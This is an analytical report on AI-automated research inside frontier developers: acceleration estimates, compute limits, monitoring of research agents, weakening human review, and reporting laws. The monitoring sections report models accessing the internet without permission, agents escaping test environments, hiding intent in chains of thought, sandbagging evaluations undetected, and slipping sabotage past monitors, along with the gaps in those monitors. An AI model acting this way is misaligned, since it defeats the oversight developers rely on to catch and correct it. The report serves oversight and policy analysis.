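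The evidence behind such judgements has sometimes been thin. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* found that this argument rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most relevant tests. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the chance of a large speed-up well before full automation.

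In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026). A private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up just below a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

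The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter in practice, but the public wording gave readers little idea of how close the company was. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

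Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi, and its system card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, according to Infobae.

Kwa points out that any threshold that counts only AI's contribution misses the speedup from growth in computing power. Computing power is tripling every year, and under Greenblatt's formula that alone multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 a year. If a company's computing power grew eightfold in two years while its researchers became 3.5 times as productive, its research would be going about five times as fast by the time AI's contribution alone had doubled its speed.

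### METR's estimate from internal data

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training-compute figures, and records of algorithmic efficiency and agent spending, and held about 15 interviews with staff. Its central conclusion is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

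The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The public version of the index showed no recent speed-up as of August. Much of the difference comes from models the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Thezvi concedes that, without them, the scores could still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

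That is roughly how sceptics had read it. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asked in September where the "intelligence explosion" was, and found that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat. METR's findings weaken his general argument, because they show that charts of released models can miss a change that has already happened inside a developer. They don't weaken his point about OpenAI, since METR studied only Anthropic.

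METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This had been one of the main alternatives to AI's own contribution, and outsiders had lacked the data to rule it out. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it regards that number as very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times faster. That is too close to the threshold of two to say with confidence which side Anthropic is on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as showing that the company had already passed the threshold.

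The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, so it may overstate the general gain. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. But the effect could grow as agents take over more of the research. Staff told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

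A doubling of pace is also compatible with a feedback loop that weakens over time. METR found no sign that algorithms, computing or data would become a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the result.

### Incentives and missing evidence

Anthropic published its code figures in June, when it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). METR's report came out in the same month as the planned offering. A company in that position benefits if people believe its products multiply the output of everyone who uses them, and it has less reason to announce that it has crossed a safety threshold. The publications fit that pattern. Anthropic gave prominence to an eightfold rise in code that it admits overstates the gain, and used cautious public wording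 about a pace that was close to double. This doesn't prove that commercial motives shaped either decision.

The companies' leaders have also given warnings that seem less convenient for them. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry", and he called on developers to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called *An Alien Mind* on the day of the research-intern announcement (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki warned of growing dangers from the acceleration and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. These warnings are some evidence that insiders believe the acceleration is real, but they can impress investors as well as alarm them, and neither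 measures the speed-up.

METR is a more independent source. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The larger problem is that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it disclosed where they depended on redacted material.

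Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if the acceleration is dangerous. But the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge whether the pace will double again.

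## How large data centres affect the pace of automated research

Outsiders can infer some of the bottlenecks at Anthropic from how data centres operate, although they can't read METR's analysis of them. A developer can turn a newly trained model into thousands of research agents within minutes. But the same chips also have to run experiments, train the next model and serve customers, so the developer can use only a fraction of the research agents that the hardware could run.

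### Copying and updating research agents

Educating one human researcher takes a couple of decades. Training a model takes months, but the result is a file that the developer can copy as often as it likes. A model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. If each server can send or receive 50 gigabytes a second, copying the file to another server takes 20 seconds. Every server that has the file can pass it on, so the number of copies can double every 20 seconds, and 10,000 servers can have it in under five minutes.

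One loaded copy of a model can serve many agents at once, because each time the chips read through the model's weights, they can produce the next token for dozens of agents. The total number of tokens the chips can produce therefore limits how many agents can run.

Improvements spread just as easily. If one member of a human team finds a better way to debug training runs, the others have to hear about it and practise it, whereas a developer can give a method to every new agent by adding it to the agents' shared instructions. A bad update would spread just as widely, so a careful developer would test each update on a few agents first, which might add hours or days.

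In terms of Burtsev's model, fast copying shortens only the last part of the delay between an improvement and its use in research, not the months of training that come before it.

Developers can save more time by using a model internally before they release it. The Indian Express listed three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. If each run took three months, the runs must have overlapped. Overlapping runs give agents frequent upgrades, but most of the ideas in each upgrade date from before its training run started.

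Agents also work without pause, and *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* stresses that most of a developer's "staff" will soon need no sleep. How much time this saves depends on the length of the experiments. Suppose a project needs ten six-hour experiments, each based on the result of the last. A person who starts one in the morning and another before going home needs five working days. An agent that starts each experiment as soon as the last one ends needs two and a half days. If each experiment takes a month, working through nights and weekends saves at most a couple of days per experiment.

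### How many agents a cluster could run

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

Suppose a cluster trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 150 billion tokens a day. Running the model takes a third as many operations per token, so the same cluster could generate three times as many:

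15 trillion ÷ 100 × (6 ÷ 2) = 450 billion tokens a day

That is 5.2 million tokens a second, enough for about 520,000 AI workers producing ten tokens a second each. The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. Forethought gives a similar figure, estimating that the computing power used to train a leading model in 2025 could run "probably hundreds of thousands" of copies at about ten words a second. Running without a break, 520,000 AI workers would put in as many hours as 2.2 million people working 40-hour weeks.

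The real number would be much lower. Chips are less efficient at running a model than at training one, because they generate each agent's text one token at a time and spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that the first stage of training achieves 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's theoretical peak. It assumes a lower percentage for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, because much of that work is running the model.

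Agents also have to read code, papers and error messages, and reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. A developer would not use all its chips for agents, either. In the *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI research is automated quickly, the leading company uses only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run its AI researchers.

The table applies these adjustments one after another. The first two numbers are illustrative, and the third is the top of AI 2027's range.

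| Adjustment | Workers at ten tokens a second |
|---|---|
| None | 520,000 |
| Chips half as efficient as in training | 260,000 |
| Four tokens read for every one written | 52,000 |
| A tenth of the chips for agents | 5,200 |

Each worker in this calculation is a stream of text, which may get much less done than a person. Forethought suggests that the first AI systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. At a thousand to one, even the unadjusted 520,000 workers would do the work of about 520 experts. Later improvements in efficiency would raise that number.

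A developer could also run fewer agents at higher speed, such as 52,000 at 100 tokens a second instead of 520,000 at 10. This may be better, since faster thinking added more to progress than extra researchers did in Forethought's simulation.

For comparison, Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents on its main internal platform in August. If each wrote ten tokens a second, they would produce 26 billion tokens a day, about 6 per cent of the example cluster's theoretical output. This doesn't show how close Anthropic is to its own limit, because its agents may write much faster than that or spend hours waiting for jobs to finish, and the count covers only one platform.

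*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading developer's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. Anthropic has already reached tens of thousands, on the generous assumption that every agent counts as a worker. Reaching hundreds of thousands looks feasible for a developer with several large clusters, but only if the developer takes chips away from other uses.

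### Competition for chips

Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on computing to run models for users. The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last quarter.

Denain and Wu calculate that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. The rest paid for experiments, machine-written training data, unreleased models and other research. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, where final runs took 22.6 per cent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent over a year and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million.

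Agents therefore compete for chips mainly with experiments, not with the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute that runs agents and the compute that runs experiments as separate inputs, and a shortage of either could hold research back. If the example cluster's model had 400 billion parameters, training it in 100 days would take about 12,000 H100s running at 35 per cent of their peak speed. If the developer then gave a tenth of those chips to its 5,200 agents and 35 per cent, the share in AI 2027's forecast, to their experiments, the experiments would have 4,200 chips.

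If every agent runs day-long experiments on a single chip, each gets a turn about every 30 hours. If each experiment needs 100 chips, an agent gets a turn every four months. In that case, extra agents would mostly make the queue longer, although they could also help choose which experiments to run. The number of agents worth running therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which is disputed.

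Better engineering could relieve some of the shortage. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less fully than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. An agent that monitors jobs overnight could restart a failed one within minutes, letting the developer run more experiments on the same hardware.

Serving customers seems to be taking up a growing share of the chips. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI projected spending about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis put OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a total of about $17 billion for 2025. If both figures are right, the share for research and development fell from nearly three-quarters in 2024 to just over half in 2025.

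A developer that wanted faster research could move some computing capacity from customers to research. If all of OpenAI's compute outside research served customers, moving it to research would have raised the research compute budget by 36 per cent in 2024 and by about 85 per cent in 2025. But the company would lose the income that helps pay for the chips, and its customers would notice at once.

Developers can change how they divide their research compute much less visibly. The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models, for example, grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report three things to the public, including how they allocate compute. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research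 compute, but 12 per cent of the compute for research carried out by AI, according to company figures reported by Soni of Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

### Training time, failures and power

Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably from May to September 2024. Developers partly choose how long a run lasts. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks market pressure probably led OpenAI to decide against a larger run, which would have taken more time and compute. Forethought expects stronger pressure for short runs during a takeoff, when a model that takes months to train might be out of date before it is finished.

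Hardware failures slow long training runs. If a chip fails on average once every five years, a run on 100,000 chips would have about 55 failures a day, or one every 26 minutes. The chips in a training run usually work in lockstep, so a single failure can halt the run until software brings in a spare and restarts from the last saved copy. If each failure stops the run for five minutes, the run loses about a fifth of its time. Failures matter much less to research agents, because a broken chip interrupts only the agents using it, and they can resume elsewhere from their saved work.

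Developers usually have to arrange buildings and electricity for more chips a year or more ahead. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business, as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That would power about 675,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including the server and cooling, which is 7 to 17 times the number used to train GPT-4.5.

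A takeoff that lasted a few months would therefore run mainly on hardware that the developer had ordered before it began. The developer's stock of chips would still grow as those orders arrived, rather than staying fixed as growth models assume. If OpenAI's computing capacity tripled over a year at a steady percentage rate, it would grow by about 70 per cent in six months without any new orders.

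### Owned and rented data centres

In 2024 OpenAI owned hardly any AI compute and used Microsoft's data centres. MiniMax rents all its research compute, and Z.ai appears to rent most of it. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. As a first guess, Epoch AI assumes that each company's AI lab uses about half of that company's compute. The rest goes to other uses, such as serving Google's cloud customers and recommending posts and videos.

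A company that owns its data centres can move chips to AI research from its other businesses. If Google DeepMind uses half of Google's chips, management could in principle double DeepMind's supply without buying any more, though Google would have to break promises to its cloud customers to do so. A developer that rents has to find a provider with spare chips and agree a price, but it can sometimes expand sooner than a company that has to build a new data centre.

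Many developers do some of both. SpaceX built data centres for its own AI work and now rents some of the capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

Renting from several clouds protects a developer against a shortage or breakdown at any one of them, but it creates more engineering work. Clouds differ in their chips and networks, so staff have to adapt the training code and check that the model behaves the same way on each. AI agents are already good at this work, so using several clouds should become easier as research becomes more automated.

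There is little sign that owning data centres makes research faster. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, yet METR estimates that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace of progress over the following year. Anthropic was also securing more compute during that time, so chips may still be important. Ownership may matter more to whether outsiders can stop the research, since a cloud provider can close a customer's account.

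### Spreading the work over many sites

Suppose a developer had to divide its chips among ten sites in different regions. Its agents would hardly be affected, because they mostly exchange text and code, which take up little space. A new model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up 800 gigabytes, and sending it to each site over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take about a minute. Small experiments would also run as before, since each would fit inside one site.

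Large training runs would be harder to split between sites. The chips in a run normally have to combine their results after each step before any of them can start the next. If the example run processed 16 million tokens per step, each step would take about nine seconds. Exchanging 800 gigabytes between sites after each step would add 64 seconds, so the 100-day run would take more than two years.

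Faster links would help, and so would exchanging results less often. In some training methods, each site works alone for a hundred steps or more before the sites combine their results. With one exchange every hundred steps, the delay in the example falls to less than a second per step, and the run takes about 107 days. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse, and a method that works for small models may not work as well in the largest runs.

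Smaller sites would therefore slow automated research mainly by slowing the largest training runs and any experiments close to them in size. They would also make the research harder to interrupt. A power cut at one of ten equal sites would stop about a tenth of the agents, and the rest could continue with their own copies of the model.

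## What developers can see of research done by AI agents

A developer runs all its research agents on machines it owns or rents, and those machines can keep records of the agents' work. If two hundred agents test variants of a data filter, for example, each submits its code as a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before it joins the shared codebase. The scheduler logs the jobs, and network equipment logs the connections. The agents' software can save everything they read and write, including their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

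| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | What an agent altered, and who or what approved it | Whether anyone understood the change |
| Job schedules | Which experiments ran, and when | Whether a job matched its description |
| Chip use | Large workloads that nobody planned | What the computation was for |
| Network traffic | Connections to outside machines, large transfers | Activity within a single machine |
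| Agents' messages and commands | What agents did and told each other | Why they did it |
| Written reasoning | Plans and doubts before an action | Anything the model didn't write down |

Together, these records also show how much research the agents are doing. Anthropic based its automation index partly on such records, and METR notes that the company's February risk report relied partly on unpublished monitoring for signs of acceleration. A developer should therefore notice a jump in its agents' activity well before outsiders do. It is harder to tell how much of a new model's improvement came from the agents' ideas. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on this from the leading developers.

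### The case for central hosting

A hosted agent generates every token on the developer's chips and runs every experiment through the developer's scheduler. The developer can search and replay the agent's whole history, and can stop the agent at any point. In principle, this makes AI researchers much easier to supervise than human ones, who can work out an idea on the way home without their employer having any record of it.

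Some of OpenAI's recent experience supports the argument. When a model in training reached the live internet without permission in September 2026, the company's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also ran its newer monitors on records of July's attack on Hugging Face. When replayed, the records triggered an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI expanded the system after the attack and knew what it had missed.

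That attack also shows that the argument is flawed, because a developer can control a machine without watching it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover all training and inference with tools. In August the company extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

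The first stage of the new system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detection. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it covers. At that rate, monitoring the 30,000 agents that Anthropic counted in August would take about as much computing as running 6,000 more.

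Developers still monitor their AI agents unevenly. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that alerts reach people only during working hours, except in OpenAI's frontier training, and that OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex traffic. Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact. It checks only a 0.2 per cent sample of some traffic, and the incidents in its cybersecurity tests happened in the traffic it monitors this way.

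Outside reviewers have found weaknesses at both companies. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

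Gaps like these matter more for research agents than for most software, because the agents have what Sarma and colleagues call insider-level access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models. They warn that a compromised agent could subtly influence later AI systems.

### More output than people can read

Even if monitoring covered everything, developers would need many people to read it all. An agent that writes ten tokens a second around the clock produces 864,000 tokens a day. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through about 160,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so reading one agent's output would take more than five people. Real agents spend much of their time waiting, but 30,000 of them writing at a tenth of that rate would still require about 16,000 readers.

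Developers don't need to read everything agents write. They have usually relied on reviewing the code that agents submit, which is a small fraction of the text. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to that review when AI writes most of the code. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer, and the company put no limit on spending on the tools.

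By April 2026, AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that got at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that got an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

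The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved twice as many pull requests as before without commenting.

Quality didn't visibly suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss many defects. The result is less reassuring for an AI developer. Customers soon notice a bug in customer-support software, but a mistake in scoring a training run might only make the model slightly worse or slightly less honest, which is harder to detect.

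Open-source AI projects are closer to the work in question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined such projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, so a developer that tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have seen little wrong. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the earlier rate for those pull requests, and to 36 per cent for those with signs of AI use. Reviewers therefore wrote roughly as many comments as before, on nearly three times as much code.

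### Code that AI writes and reviews

The obvious remedy is to have AI do the reviewing. Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of them before they reached users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is a real improvement, since the checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, but the AI reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

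AI review doesn't seem to solve the problem of having too much code for people to check, either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on a survey and interviews with developers, found no support for the idea that it does. This finding is hard to interpret, because the teams with the most to review may be the ones that turn to AI. An AI reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both are versions of the same model.

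The larger problem is that people stop understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who described days when everything broke and they realised they had "no idea what I've been up to". These are anecdotes, but some experimental evidence is consistent with them. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, programmers who used AI while learning a new code library understood it less well and were worse at debugging. They were not significantly faster on average.

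Anthropic's automation index allows for this loss, because Claude can "lead" a task even if the person who approves the result doesn't understand it.

### Models whose workings nobody understands

Even a person who read and understood all the code would not know how the finished model would behave. Training code specifies how to adjust the weights, and the model's behaviour results from billions of those adjustments. A reviewer can confirm that a filter removes the easiest mathematics problems, but can't tell from the code whether the resulting model will be more likely to cheat. Developers learn that by testing the model, and they can only test situations they have thought of.

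The detectors in the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring partly get around this. They look for patterns in a model's internal activity that tend to accompany misbehaviour, so they can raise an alarm even if nobody can explain the pattern. They are less useful for finding out what a model is trying to do when it does something new.

### Written reasoning that may mislead

Chains of thought are valuable because they are in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading them for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. For example, two agents might make the same change to a test, one to correct a mistake in the test and the other to let a faulty program pass. A developer couldn't tell them apart from the code, but might be able to from their reasoning.

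However, a chain of thought is text the model generates rather than a log of its computation, and it can leave out what drove a decision. Training can make this worse. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when the company penalised models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions warned that there was "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist" (quoted in Crouse, *Monitor AI’s Decision-Making Black Box*, 2025).

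By September 2026, developers could see less of the research done by AI agents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation undetected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors.

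OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, which suggests the problem may mostly affect tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors that raised the flags rely on written reasoning, though, a model that reveals less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

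Future model designs could let developers see even less. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its work through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. This would undermine much current monitoring, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all depend on reading chains of thought.

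### The bare minimum safeguards

At a two-day workshop in 2025, 20 people from research, industry, civil society and policymaking agreed on what developers should have in place before AI took over their research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the results as four recommendations tied to two thresholds.

A developer reaches the first threshold when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If agents multiply everyone's productivity by the same factor, this happens once the factor is above two. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic was about 2.5, whereas the technical staff METR surveyed estimated the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic was therefore probably near or past the threshold by mid-2026. Clymer and colleagues had warned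 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

By that point, they recommend, a developer should:

1. thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems and establishes that they are safe
2. be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting training runs without permission

No company has shown that it meets the first recommendation. Bodkin and colleagues found no published scheme that requires staff to prove they understand the work before development continues, and the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their agents don't measure staff understanding. Staff may still understand the most important parts. But the recommendation is also that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it, and they increasingly rely on AI to check code and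 monitor agents.

To test whether people at a developer understand the research they are responsible for, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and, at short notice, question those people, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the developer would have to pause any release that depended on that work. If a quarter of a developer's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits. Nobody has tried the scheme at an AI developer yet.

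OpenAI comes closest to meeting the second recommendation, because it now monitors all tool use by its most capable models and has a procedure for pausing suspicious work. It still meets the recommendation only in part, because of the flaws that reviewers found and the limits on when alerts reach people. Anthropic is further away because it relies on delayed review and sampling. According to Diario TI, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to the safeguards. Google DeepMind also describes a layered monitoring system, but unlike the other two, it has not published an outside review.

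The second threshold is more extreme. AI reaches it when agents could, within about a year, improve AI enough to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would have to make those improvements with only a handful of people helping and less than 100 times the computing used to train a leading model. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never reach this threshold. Before it does, they want developers to tell their governments quickly about any catastrophic risks that emerge, and to secure their software against theft by anyone, including well-funded attackers, their own staff and the AI systems themselves.

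No developer has shown that its security is that good. OpenAI has begun encrypting saved copies of its models and isolating its research systems more strictly, but the unauthorised internet access in September happened after it had started tightening those controls. Clymer and colleagues expected that defending against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted work.

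## What governments, auditors and cloud providers can see

People outside an AI developer have much less information than its own staff. Most testing and regulation of advanced AI focuses on a model's release, but the model can do research inside the company long before then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, raised this problem in a November 2026 letter to the prime minister. According to a summary of the letter by the business magazine Inc. Russia, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

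A test at release can therefore come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the July attack on Hugging Face, where the trouble arose in development long before the final version that outside testers usually receive. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also warns that a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor during development. Some risks depend on whether the company's monitors cover every agent and how staff respond to an alert, which nobody can learn by testing the model.

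Test results also go out of date because better tools or more computing can make a model more capable after its developer has evaluated it (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). For instance, the Locus software added more than ten points to Claude Opus 5's score on PostTrainBench without any change to the model.

### Inferring the pace from outside

Chip purchases and power use show roughly how much computing a developer has, but they give little idea of whether the chips are serving customers, training a model or running research agents. For example, outsiders only know that OpenAI shifted much more of its research compute to coding models because OpenAI told them. Chip and power data are more useful for estimating the maximum number of agents a developer could run.

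Staff accounts can reveal changes that no meter would detect. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. IFP notes that the letter gave no specific evidence for its claims, including the claim that full automation is close. Such a letter shows that many insiders are worried, but a government can't use it to determine whether research is going 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before.

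Released models are the most common evidence of AI progress, but in 2026 they were misleading. Epoch AI's tests of released models did not show the rough doubling in the pace of progress that METR later found at Anthropic by looking at unreleased models.

Suppose, for example, that a developer's best models improve by 15 points a year on a capability index, and that it releases each model four months after starting to use it internally. If the pace doubles, the developer gains ten points over the next four months, which would previously have taken eight months, while outsiders still see the old trend. Outsiders would then need several more releases to tell a new trend from one unusually good model.

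### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some internal use of AI models. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover risks from the companies' own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these internal-use risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

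None of this requires a company to disclose how much of its research AI does. A developer could report a low risk of catastrophe every quarter while its agents took over most of the research. SB 53 requires a detailed report on each new model, but only when the company makes the model available to others.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish a framework that applies to internal use. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Yet according to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. In California, this is because most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk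 and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Another weakness of such laws is that companies assess themselves. SB 315 in Illinois provides for audits from 2028, which could help, but leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have said AI research could be fully automated by that year.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards by the time it goes on the market.

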